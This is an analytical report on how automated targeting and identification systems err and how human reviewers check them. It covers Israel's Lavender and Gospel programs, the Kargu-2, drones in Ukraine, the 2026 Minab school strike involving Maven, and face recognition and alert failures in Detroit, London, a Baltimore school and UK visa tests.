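The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and the army reduced this to one when the war began. But a soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked with no confirmation at all. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The same person accepted cutting the work in half during a war, but objected that "they sometimes cut all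 the work".

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) take a firmer view. They write that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their only source is the Post's article, which partly supports them. It makes seconds-long checks look less typical, but it also contains separate testimony that some targets received almost no check. That testimony is not fully independent of +972's reporting, because the Post's sources spoke months after +972 published and may have included some of the same people.

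Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the target. Very short checks probably took place for some junior targets in the first weeks, but the evidence does not show that they were the rule.

The length of the list did not make such short checks unavoidable either. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If half of them had done nothing but vet Lavender's list for 12 hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people in a little over ten days. The real task was harder, because the soldiers had other work and a militant's location can change within hours. Still, commanders largely chose the pace, which a Patriot crew cannot do when a missile appears to be closing on it.

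Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about thresholds, and +972's sources agree with them. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets and that the team then accepted lower scores. The threshold determined how many doubtful cases reached an officer, who could reject them after a check. A weak check does more harm when the threshold is low, so the two explanations support each other.

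Other human decisions may have mattered more than either. Commanders decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing was a target regardless of rank, and that the army could bomb junior members at home. In earlier wars the army had reserved such attacks for senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, puts the ratio in this war at about 15 civilians for a low-level militant, which fits +972's account. Eliminating Lavender's errors would not have saved the families of correctly identified militants.

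The timing also limits how much of the bombing can be attributed to Lavender. In the first five days of the war, half of the 2,687 targets the army bombed were what it calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Former planners told +972 that such strikes were meant to put pressure on civilians. According to +972's chronology, the army did not authorise the general use of Lavender until more than a week later.

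The Post's sources say that the target bank ran low and that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without pausing. Some of them argue that commanders could adopt looser rules only because automation supplied so many low-level targets. This would mean that the programs raised the death toll mainly by increasing the number of strikes, even if each recommendation was no worse than an analyst's. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it without knowing how many targets the army would have attacked with analysts alone.

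It is also unclear whether analysts would have made fewer errors per target. Two people told the Post that an audit had found one language program less accurate than a human officer, and other software missed Arabic slang. But B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The mistakes of the analysts who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul show that B.'s worry about human judgement is reasonable. A fair comparison would require the results of the sample check and of an equally careful check of targets that people had found without Lavender.

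Senior commanders may also not have known which findings came from the programs. Reports to them did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or an analyst, and one former official doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew. A commander who did not know which findings were Lavender's predictions could not treat those predictions with extra caution.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

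In Gaza, people approved the strikes, even if their review was brief. The Kargu-2 drone became famous for supposedly killing without any human approval. It is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and dives into its target. It can steer itself by machine vision or fly under an operator's control.

The claim about drones that select targets goes back to two paragraphs in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). They cover the spring of 2020, when Turkish-backed forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that these autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

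The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out any particular attack, and remotely piloted Turkish drones were operating in the same campaign. The programming shows what the Kargu-2 could do but does not establish that anyone used this capability on a given day, just as the existence of a Patriot battery's automatic mode does not prove that the mode was on.

Many press accounts combined this passage with the phrase "significant casualties" from the next paragraph of the panel's report. One press article, reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies the phrase to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, the sentence containing the phrase follows one about the Pantsir, a Russian-made air-defence system, and most naturally means that many Pantsirs were lost. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The press article concedes that the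 panel did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, reads the text the same way.

The evidence is also limited because the panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it mainly needed to establish that Turkey had supplied the weapon. Turkey did not give it detailed answers about arms transfers. The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media. The drone's manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM has a commercial interest in this denial, but the panel's report does not document an attack that would refute it. The Kargu-2 may have attacked people on its own in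 Libya, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Drones with some autonomy have become more common since then. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have a strong reason to develop them, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last moments of an attack, when the drone is flying low. With automatic final guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the video feed, and software then follows its image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

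In such an attack, a person has already detected, identified, selected and approved the target, and the drone only completes the strike. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. It can still go wrong in ways that a piloted drone would not. The software might lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock onto another nearby, and a pilot who notices a civilian after the drone stops receiving commands cannot call it off. But if the pilot mistook an ambulance for a military truck, the original error would be the pilot's.

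Russia's V2U drone reportedly searches an area and chooses a target from the objects it finds. This description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is examining an enemy's weapon. Wreckage can reveal a processor, a camera and perhaps a trained model, but it is less likely to show whether the crew selected the target before launch. Ukraine's decision-support programs, including Delta and Kropyva, combine battlefield data and recommend options. They resemble the Gospel more than the V2U because people decide whether to attack.

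In late 2026, a joint statement by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots referred to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already being tested and deployed, but it named no incident. Anews, also in late 2026, described the spread of autonomous functions in military systems but identified no attack in which a drone selected its own target.

None of these accounts traces a wrongful death to a drone's own selection of a target. This is weak evidence that no such death has occurred, because such a death would be unusually hard to prove. An exploding drone destroys much of the evidence, whereas a Patriot battery, its crew and sometimes its recordings remain after a mistaken launch. Survivors on the ground cannot tell whether a pilot or a program guided the drone, and the force that launched it has little reason to publish its settings. An investigator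 would need the mission file, the mode in which the crew launched the drone, and images or data showing what it had detected before it attacked.

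## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Staff had planned the strike with targeting software. American investigators interviewed the service members involved, but the Pentagon had not published their findings by late September 2026.

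The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times also published Bloomberg's article, under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said they could share only some of what they knew. Outsiders cannot check most of their account, although satellite images and a list of victims confirm some important parts.

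### Who fired, and how many people died

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the United States carried out the strike. Within days of it, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) quoted two American officials who said that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Other sources told Stewart and Ali that Israel was striking missile launch sites in western Iran, while the United States attacked launch sites and naval targets in the south, where Minab lies. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the army knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev 2026) adds that no other country in the war fired Tomahawks, and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry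 had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The time between the two missile strikes is less clear. A weapons specialist told Stewart and Ali that images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the military compound next to it. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. A gap that long might have given someone a chance to notice the error and cancel the second missile, but neither source is firm enough to establish the timing.

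The best-documented death toll is 157. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group's researchers spent months identifying victims from public sources and named 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. Of the adults, 26 worked at the school and five were parents who also lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people and injured 95 to 111.

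Other totals differ partly because they count different things. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev, although the categories he listed add up to 155. In March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of a reported 168 pupils, teachers and others in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes Iranian state media as giving 168 children and 14 teachers. That figure for children may be a mislabelled total for all the dead, since 168 is also the top of Airwars' range for everyone killed.

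An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any figure, and that the new graves did not match the claims. The objection was fair at the time. Airwars' list of names resolves most of it, though some of the list's public sources presumably come from Iran too.

### An old classification

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, according to The New Arab. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. In Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images, the dividing walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a public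 website, which Stewart and Ali found in an archive.

The main US military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting, still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The officials said one American analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same episode.

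It is also unclear what planners saw at the site. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that they used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. Commercial images from 2018 showed the walls and the playground, so an image from early 2019 should have shown them too. Either the image was older than the report suggests, or it was too poor to show such details, or somebody looked at the school and did not recognise it. A newer image would have corrected the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

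The journalist who spoke to Fox News said the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel and suggested that Iran was using civilians as shields. The building was still a school even if the pupils' parents were in the Guard, and UN investigators later found no evidence of military use.

### What Maven did

Maven Smart System, a program made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into one shared picture for staff and commanders. They use the program for tasks from choosing targets to directing forces. In the past year the Pentagon has made it central to American operations. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had generated and ranked targets for the attack on Iran, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

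In late February, the officials said, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare such lists, partly because they had to assess how well each target fitted the aims of the operation. Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

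Those minutes cover only the preparation of the list. Like every target, the site then went through further stages of the military's "kill chain". These traditionally include reviews by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches the weapon. Nobody has published how long any of these people spent on Minab.

A program that ranks targets this way takes each site's classification as given. If the database lists a building as a Guard naval facility and commanders want to destroy the Guard's navy, the program will rank the building high. Sorting the list faster does not add errors to it, but it can bring reviewers more entries, including wrong ones, in a given time, and it leaves fewer hours in which a person might look at an entry and become suspicious.

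Software played a smaller part in identifying the target at Minab than in Gaza, where Lavender reportedly predicted who was a militant. The available accounts trace the Minab target's classification to a years-old intelligence record that analysts had failed to correct. In the five steps from detection to attack, the identification was already wrong before Maven helped with the selection. People then approved the missile attack.

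This evidence does not support the claim that a chatbot chose the school, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack it. Cooper said that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the officials who criticised his command's reliance on AI also described people being involved in the process. Nobody has released Maven's records, so it is still possible that a model in the program raised the site's rank.

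Headlines that blame an "AI kill chain" are similarly misleading because the military used the term kill chain for the whole process long before Maven. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who said that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a pilot who trusted the same record could have hit the same building, even with control of the missile until the last second.

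### Did the software give a warning?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why staff expected this. Three people gave CNN a different account in July, according to The New Arab. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency".

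If staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current, they showed automation bias. If alerts appeared and officials dismissed them, the software was right, and trusting it more would have helped, at least on this point. The first error requires training and clearer information about what the program checks, and the second requires a rule that nobody can approve a target while an alert is open.

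Both accounts could be true. The platform with the alerts may not have been Maven, or the people who dismissed the alerts may not have been the people who later saw a clean list. Alerts would also have been easy to ignore if a large share of all targets had them. But no public source gives the number of alerts or shows whether one concerned Minab. This report uses a second-hand version of the CNN account, and both accounts rest on unnamed people who may want to shift the blame to another part of the system.

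Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand what they do differently from what the contract says. This is compatible with Palantir's reply, but a contract does not prevent people from believing that a program performs a check it does not, even when the program works as specified.

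The second part of the reply is harder to assess because the records that might reveal a malfunction are not public. The public evidence shows none. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the answer, and several former senior US officers now work for the company.

### The civilian-harm teams

One group's job was to look for civilians near a target. The Biden administration expanded this work after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

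People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such a review was not compulsory, but it had become routine in recent years.

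The size of the cut would have mattered even if planners had invited the remaining team member to take part. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If a basic check takes one hour per target, one person working ten hours a day would need 100 days to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need ten days. A larger team could therefore have checked the first day's list in the weeks before the attack, but only if planners had shared it early enough.

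Bloomberg acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such a check would have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year, but that judgement covers many attacks, and some of the officials may have worked on the programme. The case for such a check is unusually strong at Minab, because a reviewer who mapped the area would have had reason to look at recent images, which showed the playground. But a reviewer who consulted only the main database would have found the same outdated classification as everyone else.

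### The UN mission and the American response

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The same report accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters, which makes it hard to dismiss the mission as biased in Iran's favor. The mission's members are independent experts, not UN staff, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

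The UN mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that it was a military target. It called this failure more than negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reasoned that US forces acted recklessly and directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object.

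Awareness is the difficult part of this finding to prove. The analyst's remark from 2019 shows that somebody in the American intelligence system knew about the changes, but not that the people who approved the strike did. If CNN's sources are right that alerts about old data were ignored, that would be better evidence, because a commander who dismisses such an alert knows that the target may have changed. An investigator could also argue that anyone who approves 1,000 targets at such speed, from records of uncertain age, must expect some of them to be wrong. The pace of planning would then be part of the recklessness, not just an explanation for an honest mistake.

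The mission and Bloomberg's officials also described the intelligence differently. The mission said that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials traced the strike to an old classification of the site as a naval facility. Planners may have had both the old classification and a newer report about the commander. In that case, somebody had considered the site shortly before the attack and still missed the school, so outdated data would be only part of the explanation. Outsiders cannot check either account because the intelligence remains secret.

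The mission reached a similar conclusion about another strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd. Global Issues reports that 22 civilians died there, while The Straits Times says that 22 were killed or injured. Centcom said in March that it had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. No comparable public account explains how that target was selected, so the case provides no firm evidence about software's role.

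The Pentagon would not comment on the UN report, and Shalev writes that the mission sent Washington three letters and got no reply. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", and President Donald Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Both denials concern intent, while the mission's finding concerns recklessness and poor verification. In July Trump said he doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened.

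The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, when Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead it. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the findings. Officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. This is hard to reconcile with a July CNN report that the Pentagon had failed for months to start the final phase, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, based on the same CNN report, describes the delayed part as an intelligence review. The general may have nearly finished investigating the strike itself while a separate review of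 the intelligence, the part most relevant to how the record stayed wrong, had yet to start.

### Reviewers who shared one record

According to the officials, people took part at every stage, from the original classification to the launch, and none of them corrected the error. Having several reviewers offered less protection than it seemed to. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting an outdated record, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But if all five rely on the same database entry, none of them is likely to spot the error, and adding a sixth changes little. For example, a lawyer who is asked about a Revolutionary Guard naval facility can correctly conclude that such a facility is a lawful target and still approve an attack on a school.

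American officers rejected the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare the warnings with data from separate sensors. Commercial satellite images, the school's website and the analyst's remark provided equivalent evidence about Minab, but the process did not bring it to the people deciding. As in Gaza, the attackers largely set their own pace, since the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. A later attack might have been less of a surprise, and American commanders may have thought that this would put their own forces at greater risk.

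The case cannot show how often such errors occur. One known mistake among more than 1,000 first-day targets is a rate of about 0.1 per cent, but the real rate could be much higher, since a strike on an empty building because of an outdated record might never attract attention. The available figures also do not show whether planners without Maven would have made fewer mistakes. A team working by hand from the same database could have selected the same school, though it would probably have proposed fewer targets in the same time.

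Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Centcom has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new function had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how good it is without knowing how many anomalies it missed and how many false alerts it raised. It could have caught the error at Minab only with access to recent images or to the system that held the 2019 remark. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which CNN's sources say officials failed to do in February.

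## Measured errors of automated identification in policing, border control and schools

Outsiders do not know how often Maven's new check is wrong, but they know a good deal about face recognition errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' algorithms on photographs of people whose identities it knows. Courts and inspectors have also examined what police officers, school staff and immigration officials did when software gave them a wrong result.

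### How a face search works

Face-recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates a similarity score for any two templates. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner chooses, the system treats the two faces as the same person. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while a police search compares one photograph with every face in a database.

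In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation, Grother (2026) distinguishes two ways of running a search. In the first, the software returns only candidates who score above the threshold, so it may return nobody. In the second, which detectives use to generate leads, it returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, all eight are innocent, so Grother puts the algorithm's false-alarm rate in such cases at 100 per cent.

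A threshold removes most of these candidates, but it has to be very strict in a large database. If f is the chance that two different people match and N is the number of people in the database, a search for somebody who is not in it produces on average

false matches = f × N

Apple claims a false-match rate of about one in a million for the face recognition on its phones. At that rate, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 wrong people. For only one such search in 1,000 to return a wrong person, the rate would have to be about one in 12 billion.

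The best algorithms make few errors on good photographs. In July 2024, algorithms from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people they should have found, at a setting where one search in 1,000 gave a false match, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Biometric Update reported that by April 2025 NEC had the lowest error rate, 0.07 per cent, in NIST's test on 12 million mugshots. Ageing makes matching harder. In a test with border photographs, one algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose earlier picture was taken ten years before, when they were young teenagers.

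Security cameras rarely produce images as good as mugshots. Grother shows that very small, blurred images can give high scores to two different people, so poor quality causes false matches as well as misses. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images the right person often came first, but with a score so low that a human had to decide whether the match was real. Detectives with a bad image therefore have a reason to lower the threshold. In Grother's example, a search with the commercial product Clearview AI returned nobody at a threshold of 45 and two leads at 42. Israeli officers made the same kind of adjustment when they accepted lower Lavender scores on days without enough targets.

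An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Grother presents an algorithm whose threshold should have produced about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was one in 24,000 for pairs of young men from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa. In a database search with a nominal rate of one false alarm in 500, the actual rates were about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men and one in 16 for East Asian women.

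### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police use cameras on vans to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the force made 962 arrests after such deployments, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers arrested none of them. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that year, or about 300,000 for each false alert. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 per cent of alerts were false.

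This is a far better result than a search of 12 million mugshots would suggest, partly because a watchlist is much shorter. With a hypothetical watchlist of 10,000 people, the system would have made about 30 billion comparisons, ten of which led to false alerts. However, the count comes from the police, and a 2026 Metropolitan Police statement gives 12 false alerts, presumably for the calendar year 2025. Neither figure includes wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise.

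Eight of the ten people were black. The sample is small, but even if 40 per cent of the passers-by had been black, chance would produce eight or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The make-up of the watchlist may explain part of the difference, since the system can only match faces to people on the list.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This objection is about who is on the watchlist, so even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not resolve it.

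### What Detroit detectives did with a match

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face search returned an expired driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He was the first person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him.

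The software supplied one lead. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor video. Her choice added almost no evidence against him, because a search for the most similar face in a large database will usually find somebody who looks like the culprit, and she was judging the same resemblance from the same pictures.

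The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that the detective skipped checks that could have cleared Williams. He allegedly did not ask where Williams had been, take statements from people in the shop, or collect fingerprints or DNA. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit. The ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong* recounts that the request for an arrest warrant left out the still and did not mention that it was dark and showed a partly hidden face turned away from the camera. The magistrate therefore had little basis for doubting the match. These are the plaintiff's claims and were never tested at trial, but White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) reported that Detroit paid Williams $300,000.

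The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the terms of the June 2024 settlement, which deal mainly with what officers do after a search. Police may not hold a line-up based on a face match alone, and a match plus a line-up is never enough to request a warrant. A detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, never the one the search returned, and nobody may tell them about the match.

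Analysts must also record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but were not returned by the search. If the database held five pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the match may be due to chance similarities in lighting or pose. Prosecutors receive these records, so defence lawyers may see them too. The city also had to audit every case since February 2017 in which it had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

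An earlier reform, introduced after Williams's arrest, called for three independent sign-offs, police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the surveillance footage. As at Minab, extra sign-offs add little if everyone relies on the same evidence.

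The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. The true number could be higher, because defendants may never learn that a face search led to their arrest. Nobody publishes how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count.

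### An alert that staff had already cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns confronted Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert software that searches school camera images for guns had flagged him.

People had reviewed the alert twice by then. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. The school system's safety staff then cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

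| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert arrives for review |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal reported the alert about 11 minutes after the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the text message on a phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the student's hand. Doing so could hide the second message, which contained the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

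The human check worked, but its result did not reach the person who acted. The system sent principals the unreviewed alert "for awareness purposes" and relied on a later message to withdraw it. Sending principals only validated alerts would have prevented this, but in a real shooting it would delay their warning by perhaps two minutes. The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

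Omnilert had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Such a low rate is expected when real threats are rare, and it makes human reviewers essential. But because reviewers dismiss so many alerts, they could become more likely to dismiss a real threat.

A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag made it look like a gun, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no racial bias, because the software analyzes moving objects and not race. Allen, who is black, and his family had reason to want more evidence, since face-recognition algorithms can make more errors with some groups without being given any information about race. Only a count of false alerts by group could show whether the software is biased.

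### Voices in English tests

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* secretly filmed stand-ins taking an English test in place of foreign students in Britain, who needed the results for visa applications. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, asked the test's American provider, Educational Testing Service (ETS), how widespread the fraud was. ETS used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under different candidates' names. Two trained listeners then checked each match, and if both agreed, ETS declared the result invalid. It labelled many other results "questionable" because they came from test centres with many invalid ones.

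ETS classified 58 per cent of more than 58,000 British tests from 2011 to 2014 as invalid and 39 per cent as questionable. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2019 that the Home Office had started cancelling visas without the expertise to validate these results and before getting an expert opinion. By the time of the report, officials had removed about 2,500 people by force, and more than 7,000 others had left after being accused. The auditors accepted that cheating had been widespread, but concluded that some innocent people might have lost their visas and been unable to clear their names.

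An expert for the Home Office later estimated the false positive rate at below 1 per cent. If this means the share of invalid results that were wrong, there could have been up to about 340 errors. But the estimate covers only voice matching. If a test centre or ETS had filed a recording under the wrong name, a student who had never spoken on it could be accused even if the software and both listeners matched the voices correctly.

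In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found many weaknesses in the evidence but thought it sufficient to require an answer from the students. It then accepted that the two students before it had not cheated. In 2022 the same tribunal considered the evidence much stronger and dismissed two other appeals. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that an appeal from abroad, the only kind open to many students, was inadequate where a judge needed to hear them in person.

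By March 2019 students had won about 3,600 of some 12,500 appeals. This 29 per cent success rate is not the software's error rate, because judges could allow an appeal for other reasons, such as family life in Britain, and students who knew they were innocent were probably more likely to appeal.

### What carries over to military use

The arithmetic of large searches applies to any program that compares a population with a list of known enemies, as does the weakness of a reviewer who looks only at the evidence the machine used. Detroit's rule that police must find independent evidence before they act would suit planned attacks such as those in Gaza and Minab. Detroit police had more than a year between the theft and the arrest, but a Patriot crew may have a minute or less, which is shorter than the two minutes the Kenwood reviewers needed.

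These measured error rates do not apply to military use. Most people in a mugshot database sat still for a camera, but soldiers hide, and an enemy will try to make the software fail. Fraudsters already do this at borders. Grother describes passport photographs that blend two faces so that both people match the same document.

Police can also count their errors more easily than militaries can. An officer in London who stops a flagged person can ask for a name, then correct and record any mistake. After a missile strike, the attacker may never learn who was in the building. Militaries could measure their programs on test data, as NIST does, but this would not show how the programs perform against people trying to deceive them.

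The consequences of the two kinds of error also differ. A detective who ignores a weak match may let a shoplifter go, while an air-defence crew that ignores a real missile may die. The danger of missing a real target can justify a lower threshold for a missile battery, but it is a much weaker reason to bomb a junior militant's home or a building that will still be there the next day.

Williams could sue, and his lawyers obtained police records and questioned officers under oath. Some of the British students could appeal only after leaving the country. A person killed in an air strike can do neither, and the relatives may find that the records are secret.

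## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

School safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, while detectives in Detroit accepted a false face match and arrested Robert Williams. Neither case shows how often reviewers catch a machine's errors. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately giving people some wrong advice and counting how many act on it.

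Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff at US Central Command who expected Maven to flag outdated records risked making errors of omission. The experiments described here cover only errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to produce in a short test because people must come to rely on an alarm before it fails.

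### Why reviewers miss errors

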